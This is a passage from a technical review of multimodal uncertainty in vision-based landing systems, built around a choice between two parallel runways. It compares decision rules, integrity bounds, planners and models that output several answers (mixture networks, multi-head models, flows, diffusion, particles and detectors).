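| Land on the right-hand runway | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| Land on the left-hand runway | 500 | 900 | 995 |
| Land midway between them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go around | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The table treats landing on the grass as just as bad as landing on the wrong runway. When the two runways are equally likely to be the right one, the best action is not to land, and the worst is to steer for the average of the two positions. The midpoint minimises expected squared error, but a real landing is no safer for missing the right runway by half the distance.

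*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form of this rule for systems that may decline to answer. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, but declines if that loss exceeds the loss from declining. When all errors have the same loss, this reduces to Chow's rule (1970), under which the system accepts the most probable answer only if its probability exceeds $1 - c$, where $c$ is the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. Here $c$ is 0.01. The loss from declining can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If the aircraft is short of fuel and a go-around has a loss of 100 units, landing is better up to $q$ = 10%.

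*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. The second point matters more when the threshold is 1%. A system that estimates $q$ = 0.5% when the true rate is 2% will land, at an expected cost of 20 units, instead of going around for 10. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 comparable approaches without an error.

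### A small second peak

At $q$ = 1%, landing and going around cost the same. The posterior is then

$$p(v^c \mid x) = 0.99\,\mathcal{N}(0,\, 2^2) + 0.01\,\mathcal{N}(200,\, 2^2).$$

The posterior's mean is 0.01 × 200 = 2 m. Its variance is 2² + 0.99 × 0.01 × 200² = 400 m², so the standard deviation is 20 m. A network with a single Gaussian output would learn to output this mean and standard deviation, which look like an imprecise measurement of an aircraft near the centre line.

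Under this Gaussian, an offset of 200 m or more lies at least 9.9 standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²³. The true probability is 0.5%, because half of the second peak lies beyond 200 m. A planner that used the Gaussian would therefore calculate the expected loss from a wrong-runway landing as practically zero instead of 10 units.

Widening the Gaussian until it gives offsets beyond 200 m their true probability would raise its standard deviation to 77 m, making the estimate useless for landing. Its current standard deviation of 20 m is already ten times too large for the 99% of cases in which the first candidate is correct.

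### Error bounds with two peaks

Suppose the system reports 0 m and needs a bound that the error exceeds with a probability of at most $I$, the permitted integrity risk. Since the residual test does not reveal a mix-up of runways, no bound well short of 200 m can be valid when the second candidate's probability $q$ is greater than $I$. For $I$ = 1 in 100,000 and a standard deviation of 2 m, the smallest valid bounds are:

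| Probability of the second runway | Smallest valid bound around 0 m |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 203 m |
| 1 in 100 | 206 m |
| 1 in 2 | 208 m |

The bound jumps from about 10 m to about 200 m as $q$ rises past the permitted risk, and then hardly changes. Even when $q$ is 1 in 10,000, the bound exceeds any sensible alert limit for a runway 50 m wide, so the estimate is unusable until something rules out the second runway. When the two runways are equally likely, reporting the midpoint would reduce the bound to just under 109 m, which is still far too large.

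Leaving the second runway out of the list of faults does not avoid this. The method of Bruvik and colleagues subtracts the probability of every unmonitored fault from the integrity budget before dividing up the rest. Subtracting 1 in 100 from a budget of 1 in 100,000 gives a negative number, so no bound would satisfy the requirement.

An integrity budget can also forbid a landing that the expected-cost rule would allow. At $q$ = 0.5%, landing has an expected cost of 5 units and a go-around 10, but the risk is 500 times the budget. The two rules would agree if the cost assigned to landing on the wrong runway were 100,000 times that of a go-around. A fixed budget therefore implies a judgement of how bad the error is, even if nobody states it.

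Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, calculated bounds on position error, called protection levels, from a distribution that can have several peaks. A neural network compares a car's camera image with a three-dimensional map from 24 trial positions near each position estimate, and each comparison adds one Gaussian to a mixture. The protection level comes from the tails of this mixture, so it grows when several errors are about equally likely. On a test drive in Karlsruhe, the bounds contained the true error in about 99% of cases, which matched the permitted risk of 1 in 100.

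This supports the principle, but the test was much easier than a choice between runways. The initial estimates were within 2 m of the truth and the trial positions within 1 m of the estimates, so no candidate was far from the truth. The permitted risk was also 1,000 times higher than in the runway example, and the 15,000 test samples were too few to confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000.

The method also gives less weight to results far from the median, on the assumption that the network performed poorly there. By the published formula, a result 20 median deviations away gets about a millionth of the weight of one at the median. This protects against stray errors, but it would also nearly erase a small, real second peak.

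### What a filter for one Gaussian does

A landing system usually combines estimates from many frames. A Kalman filter keeps its estimate as a single Gaussian and combines it with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. It normally treats the errors in successive frames as independent, which is wrong when every frame shows the same two runways.

Suppose the odds are even, and the camera reports 100 m with a standard deviation of 100 m in each frame. If the true offset stays constant, the filter's standard deviation after $n$ frames is $100/\sqrt{n}$ metres. At 30 frames per second, it falls to 5 m in about 13 seconds. The filter then reports an offset that is wrong for both runways, with high confidence. With the 99/1 posterior, the standard deviation falls from 20 m to 2 m after 100 frames, and the filter's output no longer reflects the possibility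 of the second runway.

If a detector picks one runway per frame, the filter can average positions measured from two different runways. Suppose the filter estimates 0 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the detector then switches to the other runway and reports 200 m with the same standard deviation. The filter weights both equally and moves to 100 m, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 m. Engineers commonly prevent such jumps by discarding measurements too far from the prediction. But if the filter started on the wrong runway, this discards the correct measurements.

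Similar effects occur when a radar system tracks several aircraft at once and has to work out which measurement belongs to which aircraft. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) reviews two classical methods. One averages over all possible assignments, so the estimated tracks of neighbouring aircraft tend to merge. The other uses the most probable sequence of assignments, and the tracks end up further apart than the aircraft are. In four simulated scenarios, a newer method, belief propagation, avoided this excess separation and greatly reduced the merging.

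Another option is to keep a separate filter for each candidate. *Motion Planning for Global Localization in Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2015) does this for a robot that could be in any of several similar places, and weights each filter by its probability. *Motion Planning in Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces (M3P)* (2015) shows that such a system can switch to a single-Gaussian planner for the parts of a task where one Gaussian is adequate.

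### Planning with several hypotheses

Keeping both peaks helps only if the planner uses them. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle. The same action could take the robot along either of two routes, and the planner had to choose without knowing which. A planner that evaluated only the average predicted route collided in 55.6% of runs. The average route may clear an obstacle that one of the real routes hits. A planner that used the same trained model but calculated the expected cost over the whole two-peaked prediction collided in 0.25% of runs.

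A planner with a single-Gaussian model had no collisions, but its paths were about 25% longer because the wide Gaussian also covered the space between the routes. So a single Gaussian can make a planner too cautious when both peaks are large, and far too confident when one is small, as in the 99/1 example. Huang's experiment is a toy problem with two known routes, so its collision rates are weak evidence about real vehicles.

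In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026) plan a tree of paths with one branch for each hypothesis. All branches share the first second, since the vehicle can't act on information it doesn't yet have. The planner minimises the probability-weighted average cost of the branches, but the shared part must satisfy the safety constraints of every hypothesis, however improbable.

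In their simulation, a car drives past pedestrians who may step into the road. A worst-case planner prepares to stop for each of them until their intention is clear. The tree planner only makes sure that it could still stop. The costs below penalise hard acceleration and braking as well as departures from the desired speed:

| Pedestrians per km | Share who cross | Worst-case planner | Tree planner | Perfect knowledge |
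|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 65.9 (7.8 m/s) | 30.8 (10.7 m/s) | 15.5 (12.6 m/s) |
| 80 | 1% | 93.5 (5.0 m/s) | 46.5 (8.6 m/s) | 18.7 (12.4 m/s) |
| 80 | 25% | 127.6 (2.9 m/s) | 115.7 (3.9 m/s) | 115.2 (4.2 m/s) |

The tree planner halves the cost when few pedestrians cross. When many do, the car has to stop often anyway, so the gain is small. Planning took up to about 21 milliseconds, well within the 100 available.

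An intermediate path can also be reasonable during the shared segment. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) describes "maneuver-neutral" driving, which keeps a car between two options while the situation is unclear. An aircraft 8 km from the runways could likewise fly midway between the two approach paths while it waits for better information, provided that no other traffic is there, because moving 100 m sideways from that distance takes a heading change of less than one degree. Landing at the midpoint, however, would be disastrous. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) makes the related argument that uncertainty matters to the extent that removing it would improve the plan.

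However, the tree planner assumes that the ambiguity will be resolved by the end of the shared segment, and repeats this assumption each time it replans. This is reasonable for pedestrians, because it soon becomes clear whether they will cross. But if the system has no record of which runway the aircraft is cleared for, further images won't resolve the ambiguity, and the planner might keep the aircraft descending anyway. A landing plan therefore needs another branch, in which the aircraft goes around if the ambiguity remains at a set height. Phiquepal and Toussaint also note that this version of their planner cannot choose actions to gain information.

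Planners differ in how they treat the less likely branch. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) compared a planner that weights the branches by probability with one that drives as if a traffic light were green but stays able to stop. They performed about equally well when a red light was unlikely, but the weighted planner did better when one was likely. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes a method with formal guarantees for merging into traffic. The method requires every plan to end in one of two separate safe regions, ahead of the other vehicles or behind them.

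### Dropping unlikely candidates

If each of 20 observations has two possible interpretations, there are about a million combined hypotheses, so planners usually discard the unlikely ones. *MIGU* (2026), a system that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction or ask for clarification, keeps interpretations in order of probability until they total at least 90%, drops the rest, and rescales those it kept to 100%. This rule would delete the second runway from the 99/1 posterior and make the system certain of the first.

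The harm from discarding candidates depends on the costs. If the discarded candidates have a total probability of $\varepsilon$ and the worst outcome costs $C_{\max}$, the calculated expected cost of an action can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon\, C_{\max}$. With a 10% cut-off and a worst outcome of 1,000 units, the error can reach 100 units, ten times the cost of a go-around. To keep the error within 1 unit, the planner could discard at most 0.1% of the probability. A 10% cut-off may be fine for a robot whose worst mistake is fetching the wrong cup.

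### The cost of abstaining

Although a go-around has only minor consequences in the example, a system that abstained whenever a second runway was in view could abstain on nearly every approach to an airport with parallel runways. Bruvik and colleagues note that overly conservative bounds preserve integrity but reduce availability, the fraction of time that the system can be used. Their example therefore sets a second limit, of one false alarm in 100,000 for the residual test.

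Abstention can also do more harm than the errors it prevents. Suppose the system would pick the wrong runway on 1 approach in 10,000, an illustrative rate. The expected loss is 0.1 units per approach, the same as from going around on 1% of approaches. By this measure, a rule that triggers go-arounds more often than that does more harm than good, even if it catches every error. But if the loss from a wrong-runway error is 1,000,000 units, the figure implied by the stricter integrity budget, even going around on every approach would do less harm than the errors. Whether frequent abstention is justified therefore depends on the estimates of these losses.

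A go-around also becomes riskier as the aircraft descends. The Air Canada crew at San Francisco began theirs so late that the aircraft kept sinking until it was directly over an airliner. If the ambiguity comes from a missing runway assignment, the posterior will have the same two peaks on the next approach, so another attempt helps only if something changes, such as the instrument the crew use. A car may have no equally safe fallback, since stopping in a fast lane is itself hazardous.

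The usual definition of a false alarm can include justified abstentions. Gupta and Gao count a false alarm when the bound exceeds the tolerable error but the actual error does not. By this definition, a system that always abstained on the 99/1 posterior would raise a false alarm 99 times out of 100, even though the integrity budget required it to abstain every time. Engineers who tuned the system to reduce that figure would train it to ignore the second runway.

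## How can a model give several answers?

A planner can compare two runways only if the vision system reports both, each with a probability. Some models output a few candidates directly, others draw many samples from a learned distribution, and object detectors list every object they find. Most of these models can still miss the second answer, and some give unreliable probabilities.

### Mixture density networks

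Christopher Bishop introduced the mixture density network in 1994. The Gaussian network described earlier outputs one bell curve, while a mixture density network outputs $K$ of them, each with its own mean $\mu_k$, standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$. The weights add up to one. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the mixture:

$$\ell = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(v^c;\, \mu_k(x),\, \sigma_k(x)^2\big).$$

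Take the runway example with even odds, where the offset is near 0 m or near 200 m and the standard deviation is 2 m. A network with two components can match this posterior exactly:

| | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.5 | 0 m | 2 m |
| Second component | 0.5 | 200 m | 2 m |

The mixture's average loss would be 1.9, compared with 5.1 for the best single Gaussian, leaving out the same constant term as in the earlier Gaussian loss. If 99% of the training labels referred to the runway at 0 m, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.01 and the other numbers would stay the same, so a planner could read off the probability of the second runway. But the weights reflect the training labels, so the reported probability is too low if crews have clearance for the second runway more often than those labels suggest.

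The squared-sensor experiment of Baattrup and colleagues showed that two Gaussians can work well when the unknown is a single number, but problems with many unknowns are harder. In *Learning in an Uncertain World*, Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2016) trained a mixture density network with five components to locate 14 joints (28 coordinates) in photographs of people. In their example, the network gave one skeleton a probability of 98% and another 1.9%. The other three had probabilities near zero and were badly deformed. Other images gave similar results.

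The cause lies in the training. Each component learns from a label in proportion to its share of the probability density there:

$$r_k = \frac{w_k\, \mathcal{N}(v^c;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(v^c;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)}.$$

A component whose weight falls close to zero therefore almost stops learning, and its weight stays low. Rupprecht and colleagues also ran into numerical problems, because the formula for a Gaussian contains powers that grow with the number of dimensions. They had little reason to tune this method, since they were proposing a rival one. A lateral offset also has only one dimension, compared with 28 in their problem. A landing system that estimated all six coordinates of the pose would fall in between.

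### Several output heads

The rival method copies the last layer of a network several times. Each copy, called a head, gives a complete answer, but only the head closest to the label learns from it. The loss is therefore the smallest of the heads' individual losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{k}\, \ell\big(f_k(x),\, v^c\big).$$

*Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) calls this winner-takes-all training. With squared error, each head moves to the mean of the labels that are closer to it than to any other head. In the runway example, two heads would output 0 m and 200 m, and the average squared error would fall from 10,004 m² to 4 m².

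Rupprecht and colleagues tested the method on simulated videos of a car that approaches a crossing and leaves by one of three exits with equal probability. The task was to predict the last frame. A network with one output produced a blurred picture with a faint car at every exit. With three heads, the network produced three pictures, one per exit. Once the car had started to turn, its exit was no longer ambiguous, and all three heads predicted the same one.

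A head that starts far from all the labels may never be the closest, and so may never learn. To prevent this, Rupprecht and colleagues give the closest head 95% of the weight and divide the remaining 5% among the others. They note that this pulls every head slightly towards the overall average, which left faint ghost cars in the predicted pictures.

This pull could be serious for a landing system. With two heads and even odds, the first head learns from labels near 0 m with a weight of 0.95 and from labels near 200 m with a weight of 0.05. It settles at 10 m and the other head at 190 m. The error is much larger with the 99/1 posterior, because labels near 0 m are so common that, even with a weight of 0.05, they pull the second head to about 32 m, where there is no runway.

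One remedy is to start with a softened loss and gradually make it strict during training. *Compote* (2026) does this for a system that recommends products or other items, and shows that its loss matches that of an existing method, annealed multiple choice learning. By the end of training, only the head whose prediction is closest to the given answer learns from it, so the other heads are no longer pulled toward that answer.

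The heads also need scores. Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning*, point out that heads trained this way tend to over-represent rare outcomes. In the 99/1 case, an ideal pair of heads reports 0 m and 200 m, exactly as with even odds, and a planner can't tell the two situations apart. Letzelter and colleagues therefore add a second output $\gamma_k$ to each head, which estimates the probability that this head will be the closest to the label. If $k^+$ is the head that turned out to be closest, the additional loss is

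$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log \gamma_{k^+} - \sum_{k \neq k^+} \log\,(1 - \gamma_k).$$

The average of this loss is lowest when each score equals that probability, so the ideal scores here are 0.99 and 0.01. Scores also help with surplus heads. A network with 20 heads would still output 20 offsets for two runways. The offsets from heads that never learned would be meaningless, but their scores should be close to zero.

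The scores don't give the precision of each answer. Letzelter and colleagues suggest two ways to turn the output into a full distribution. One spreads each head's probability evenly over all the values closest to that head, and the other puts it all on the head's own value. For offsets between −300 m and 300 m, the first would spread the probability of the runway at 0 m over all offsets from −300 m to 100 m, and the second would imply perfect precision. A landing system would also need a standard deviation for each head.

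Over-representing rare outcomes is an advantage in safety-critical systems. With two heads and squared error, placing one head on each runway gives a lower loss than placing both on the first, as long as the second runway accounts for more than about 1 label in 15,000. Training may still not find this solution. An accurate score for such a rare runway is also hard to learn, because even a few examples require many thousands of images.

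### Probabilities on a grid

Another approach divides the range of possible values into cells and gives each cell a probability. Offsets from −300 m to 300 m, for example, could be divided into 600 cells of 1 m each. The network outputs a score for each cell, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability in the cell that contains the label. This is a heatmap like the one used to locate runway corners, but without the averaging step. If the two offsets are equally likely, an ideal network would put about 10% of the probability in the cell centred on each offset and almost none at the midpoint.

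Implicit-PDF, which Murphy, Esteves and colleagues published in 2021, can give several answers for an object's orientation. Its network takes an image and one trial orientation and outputs a score. The system scores a grid of orientations this way and normalises the scores into probabilities. Murphy and colleagues tested it on pictures of symmetric solids, such as a cube with identical faces, which looks the same in 24 orientations. Each training picture's label gave only one of the valid orientations, but the network learned to assign probability to the others too.

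The grid does not restrict the number or shape of the peaks, but its size grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Covering all orientations at a spacing of 5° takes about 119,000 cells, and halving the spacing multiplies this by eight. A full pose has six unknowns, and dividing each into 100 intervals would produce a trillion cells. A system can search a coarse grid first and refine only the promising cells, but it may then miss a narrow peak that falls between the coarse points.

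### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts from a simple distribution and bends it into a complicated one. The network learns an invertible function that converts a pose $y$ into a point $z$ of the simple distribution, given the features $c$ of the input. During training, it converts the true pose into $z$ and maximises

$$\log p(y \mid c) = \log p_0(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial z}{\partial y} \right|,$$

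where $p_0$ is the simple distribution and the last term corrects for local stretching. To generate poses, the system draws random points from $p_0$ and applies the function in reverse.

*You Only Flow Once* (Mueller, Hoefler and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow to estimate human poses from radar. Radar returns only a sparse set of points and often misses hands and feet, so many poses fit the same measurement. The system generates 200 poses in 10.8 milliseconds. Two diffusion models, which produce each sample in many small steps, took 25 and 237 milliseconds.

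The flow's uncertainties were also more reliable. Across three data sets, including recordings from rooms absent from the training data, its 95% ranges contained the true coordinate in 89–95% of cases, compared with 51–65% for the slower diffusion model. The average position error was about the same (6.2 cm against 6.5 cm in one test), so the flow's advantage was mainly in its stated uncertainty. In that test, its ranges were about three times as wide as the diffusion model's.

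Mueller and colleagues' evaluation is a limited test of whether the model captures separate peaks. It checks calibration one coordinate at a time. If an arm points either forwards and up or backwards and down, samples that wrongly combine forwards with down could pass, because each coordinate would still have the right range. The final estimate is also the average of the 200 poses, so in the runway example it would again be 100 m.

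When the peaks are far apart, flows tend to produce samples between them. Suppose the simple distribution is a standard Gaussian and the function maps its left half to offsets near 0 m and its right half to offsets near 200 m. Because the function is continuous, it must pass through every offset in between. If its slope is at most 1,000 m per unit, going from 10 m to 190 m takes at least 0.18 units, and about 7% of the samples land on the grass between the runways. Keeping this below 1% requires a slope of about 7,200 m per unit, although a few metres per unit is enough over most of each peak.

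Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove a general version of this limit, which applies to flows and to diffusion models that turn noise into samples without adding more along the way. The smoother the function, the fewer well-separated modes it can give a substantial probability. They also trained flow models to steer a point past obstacles in four simulated tasks:

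| Task | Number of valid routes | Steepness relative to the distance between routes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 41% |

In the last two tasks, the model covered all or nearly all of the valid routes but also produced many invalid ones between them. These tasks have more routes as well as gentler functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steepness. The results still show that a model can find every mode and give poor samples.

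### Diffusion models

A diffusion model also starts from random noise, but removes it gradually. For training, the system adds a known amount of noise to a true value, and the network learns to predict that noise. Snelgar and colleagues use the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, y_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right) \right\|^2\right].$$

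Here $y_0$ is the true value, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. The step number $t$ sets $\bar{\alpha}_t$, which determines how much of the original value remains.

This is a squared error, which earlier led to mode averaging, but here the average changes as the noise shrinks. Suppose the current noisy offset is 120 m (ignoring the rescaling in the formula). With noise of 100 m, either runway could have produced it, and the best guess at the original offset is an average of about 120 m. With noise of 30 m, the runway at 200 m is 85 times as likely as the other, and the best guess is 198 m. Samples therefore start near the middle and move to one runway or the other over the steps.

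Snelgar and colleagues train their diffusion model only on three-dimensional human poses, without images. A separate detector locates the joints in a photograph, and each sampling step moves the sample towards poses that match them. The diffusion model supplies the prior and the detector the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. However, the method multiplies the detector's influence by a hand-picked factor, so the share of samples near a pose isn't necessarily its probability. It also summarises the detector's heatmap for each joint with a single Gaussian, which would merge two peaks before the diffusion model could use them.

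A diffusion model can also nearly drop a mode by itself. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) examined robots that learn from demonstrations and can do a task in several ways. An ordinary diffusion model pushed a T-shaped block by its less common route in only 2.4% of attempts, and a change to how training pairs noise with actions raised this to 35%. If a landing system understated the chance of the second runway by a similar factor of about 15, it would report a real chance of 10% as 0.7%. That is below the 1% threshold in the earlier example, so the aircraft would land when it should go around.

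Even perfect samples can miss a small peak. If the second runway has a probability of 1%, there is a 13% chance that none of 200 samples falls on it. If its probability is 1 in 100,000, the system needs about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A flow avoids part of this problem because the system can calculate the density at a known candidate directly.

### Particle methods

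When the geometry of a scene is known, a system can calculate how well any pose fits the image, so it can explore the posterior without a trained network. SteinPnP, the solver of Lardinoit and colleagues, represents the posterior by 100 trial poses called particles. It moves each particle repeatedly in the direction

$$\phi(\theta) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \Big[ k(\theta_i, \theta)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log p(\theta_i \mid \mathcal{D}) + \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i, \theta) \Big],$$

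where $P$ is the number of particles, $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the detected points, and $k$ is large when two particles are close together. The first term moves particles towards more probable poses, and the second pushes them apart so that they don't all gather at one point. SteinPnP rescales these moves according to how sharply the probability changes.

In the basic procedure, particles can't easily cross the improbable region between two peaks, so they may never reach the second one. If they do occupy both peaks, the number at each depends on where they started instead of on the posterior.

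To find more peaks, SteinPnP computes each starting pose from three randomly chosen points with random noise added. It later groups the particles by peak, estimates the total probability under each peak, and adds or removes particles so that the number at each peak is proportional to that probability.

Lardinoit and colleagues tested this on 1,800 simulated views of flat point layouts, which often have two plausible poses. They compared each result with a reference from a slow but thorough sampling method. The mismatch score is near zero when two distributions agree, and all figures are medians:

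| Method | Mismatch with the reference | Rotation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteinPnP | practically 0 | 8.2° | 0.98 s |
| SteinPnP without the final rebalancing | 0.056 | 8.2° | 0.67 s |
| DLSU, a solver with one Gaussian | 0.065 | 8.4° | 0.14 s |
| EPnPU, a solver with one Gaussian | 0.116 | 8.5° | 0.007 s |
| Reference method | practically 0 | not reported | 35 s |

Finding the second peak without correcting its weight was hardly better than using one Gaussian. The rotation errors are also nearly the same for all the solvers, because each reports only one pose for this comparison and the data often don't indicate which pose is right. The extra second of calculation shows that another pose is possible but doesn't improve the first guess.

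The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the assumed pixel noise. Suppose that, under the assumed noise, one pose is 7.4 times as probable as the other, a split of 88% to 12%. If the real noise is twice as large, the correct split is 62% to 38%.

SteinPnP would not find the neighbouring runway, because the solver receives the real-world coordinates of one runway's corners and treats their match to the image as certain. Every particle would be a pose relative to that runway. Engineers could run the solver once for each runway on the map, but two identical parallel runways would fit equally well, so the image would not change their relative odds.

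### Object detectors that return a list

An object detector looks for every runway in the image and returns a list, instead of estimating a single offset. Training matches each annotated runway to one entry in the list. The loss penalises errors in that entry's position and also trains a confidence score, which should be high for real runways and low for empty entries. Two runways therefore don't produce conflicting labels, because each has its own entry.

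If the system then computes a pose from each entry's corners, measuring from that runway's own centre line, its output for the running example might be:

| Entry | Confidence that it is a runway | Lateral offset | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 0.97 | 200 m | 2 m |

Each of these confidences estimates whether a runway is present, not whether the aircraft is cleared to land on it. They don't add up to one, because both runways exist. The weights of a mixture density network do estimate the probability that each runway is the one the aircraft is cleared for, but these estimates reflect how often each was the correct one in the training set. With a list, the designers can supply that information separately, for example from the landing clearance, and don't need to retrain the detector when the runway in use changes.

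Extra answers can reduce accuracy. Rupprecht and colleagues also used their model's output heads to name all the objects in a photograph. On one standard test, average precision rose from 86.9% with one head to 87.6% with nine, but fell back to 87.0% with thirteen. They attribute the decline to heads naming objects that weren't there. A detector with poor confidence scores has the same problem.

Missing entries are more dangerous, because if the detector misses the second runway, the list looks exactly like the list for an image with one runway. Detectors also commonly delete a box that overlaps a higher-confidence one, since it is probably a duplicate, but this can remove a real second runway. Parallel runways are usually far enough apart to avoid this. In the earlier example of a camera three nautical miles away, the near edge of a runway 50 m wide spans about 23 pixels, and the centre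 lines are 94 pixels apart. The boxes of crossing runways can overlap much more.

A list of objects doesn't help when a single object has several possible values. A tilted marker, for example, has two possible poses that mirror each other, but a plain detector gives it one entry with one pose. To represent both poses, the entry needs its own mixture or set of particles.

### Run time, probabilities and failures

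| Method | Run-time cost | Probabilities | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | One pass through the network | Weight and spread for each candidate | One component takes nearly all the weight; unstable with many unknowns |
| Heads with scores | One pass | Score for each candidate, but no spread | Unused heads; softened training pulls answers together |
| Grid | One score per cell | Probability for each cell | Too many cells for a full pose |
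| Normalizing flow | 10.8 ms for 200 samples | Density at any value | Improbable values between distant peaks |
| Diffusion model | 25–237 ms for 200 samples | Share of samples | Ranges too narrow; modes nearly vanish |
| Particles (SteinPnP) | About 1 s | Share of particles, after rebalancing | Missed peaks; depends on the assumed noise and point matches |
| Object detector | One pass | Confidence that each object exists | Missed or duplicate objects; one value per object |

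Flows and diffusion models were timed on a graphics card and SteinPnP on an ordinary processor, so the times are not directly comparable. Still, a solver that takes a second is too slow for a camera that records 30 frames per second, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 70 m in that second. The solver might check an occasional frame while a faster method handles the rest.

For the two runways, a list is the most natural choice because the ambiguity is between objects. Mixtures and scored heads suit a single quantity with a few possible values. None of the experiments above used landing images with two runways, so this ranking is inferred from how the methods work.

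### Does representing several modes help in practice?

The best evidence against richer outputs comes from robotics. Diffusion and flow models became popular there partly because demonstrations often show several ways to do a task, but in the benchmark comparison described earlier, Pan and colleagues found that simple regression usually did about as well. They argue that previous comparisons favoured the generative models by giving them better networks.

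To explain the remaining differences, Pan and colleagues built a policy that predicts a single action in two steps. The first step makes an initial prediction, and the second, trained to recover correct actions from slightly noisy ones, refines it. Although this policy can't represent two modes, it succeeded in 82.2% of attempts on the hardest group of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 81.6% for a flow model and 78.0% for ordinary regression. They conclude that the generative models' advantage comes from refining actions in supervised steps, with noise added during training.

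In another test, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with those of a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. The flow model succeeded 72% of the time and regression 64%, compared with 78% and 58% with the human demonstrations. The gap therefore shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, which is more than the "slight" change they describe. They acknowledge that some of the original advantage may have come from variation in the human data, and claim only that several modes can't explain the whole difference.

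Datres and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sides. They estimated how many distinct actions the demonstrations contain for similar situations. In five standard simulated benchmarks, the average was between 1.0 and 1.2, so a richer model had almost no alternative actions to represent, and regression was competitive. They then recorded demonstrations in which a surgical robot could grasp a piece of tissue in either of two ways, and regression averaged the two and never succeeded.

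Even there, a model didn't need both modes. One of their generative models collapsed to a single way of grasping and still succeeded 85% of the time. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* found that restoring the neglected modes left performance about the same in simple simulated tasks but lowered success on two real-robot tasks, from 75% to 60% and from 100% to 90%. Jia and colleagues take the middle position that several modes matter only at certain decision points. They inject noise only at those points so that the model learns faster elsewhere.

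These results transfer only partly to estimation. As Pan and colleagues put it, a robot has to find a single effective action, not reproduce every possible one. But only one of the two runways is correct, so neglecting a mode, which can be harmless for the robot, can cause a 200 m error for the aircraft.

Their explanation for the missing modes may not apply to landing images either. Robot data sets contain few demonstrations compared with the variety of possible observations, so they rarely include two nearly identical situations with different actions. A collection of a million landing images contains many similar views of the same runways. If the labels follow the assigned runway, similar images are much more likely to have conflicting labels.

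The benefit also depends on what the rest of the system does with the output. SteinPnP barely improved the accuracy of a single reported pose, and the radar study averages its samples into one final pose. In Huang's simulation, by contrast, the robot avoided nearly all collisions because the planner used both peaks instead of only their average.

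## How can a system tell that there is a second answer?

A system has to detect that there is more than one candidate answer before it can abort the landing or ask a person to choose. Simple checks count the candidates or compare their scores, and more formal ones examine the whole posterior. All of them require the model's output before it is reduced to a single value, so even a model that represents both runways is of little use if a later step keeps only the best candidate.

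### Counting and comparing candidates

An object detector returns a list of detections, so the simplest check is to count those whose confidence exceeds a threshold and raise an alarm if there are two or more. On a clear day, both runways have a confidence close to 1 and the check works. If haze lowers the confidence of one runway to 0.3, a check with a threshold of 0.5 counts only the other runway and raises no alarm.

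Thresholds like 0.5 suit tasks in which missing an object is about as bad as reporting one that isn't there. Suppose an uncertain object's confidence $c$ is the probability that it is a runway. Suppose also that if it is one, the clearance is equally likely to be for either runway. The chance that the aircraft should land there is then $c/2$. With the costs used earlier, a go-around is better once this chance exceeds 1%, so the system should count every object with a confidence above 0.02. At that threshold, the system would probably also count roads and taxiways, and each would set off an alarm.

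Non-maximum suppression, which deletes overlapping boxes, can also remove evidence of a second answer. Detectors usually measure overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two crossing runways have boxes of 100 × 60 and 80 × 70 pixels with the same centre. They share 4,800 of 6,800 square pixels, an overlap of 71%, so a detector that deletes boxes with more than 50% overlap would keep only one runway. Comparing corners instead of boxes would avoid this, because duplicate detections of one runway have nearly the same corners, while crossing runways do not.

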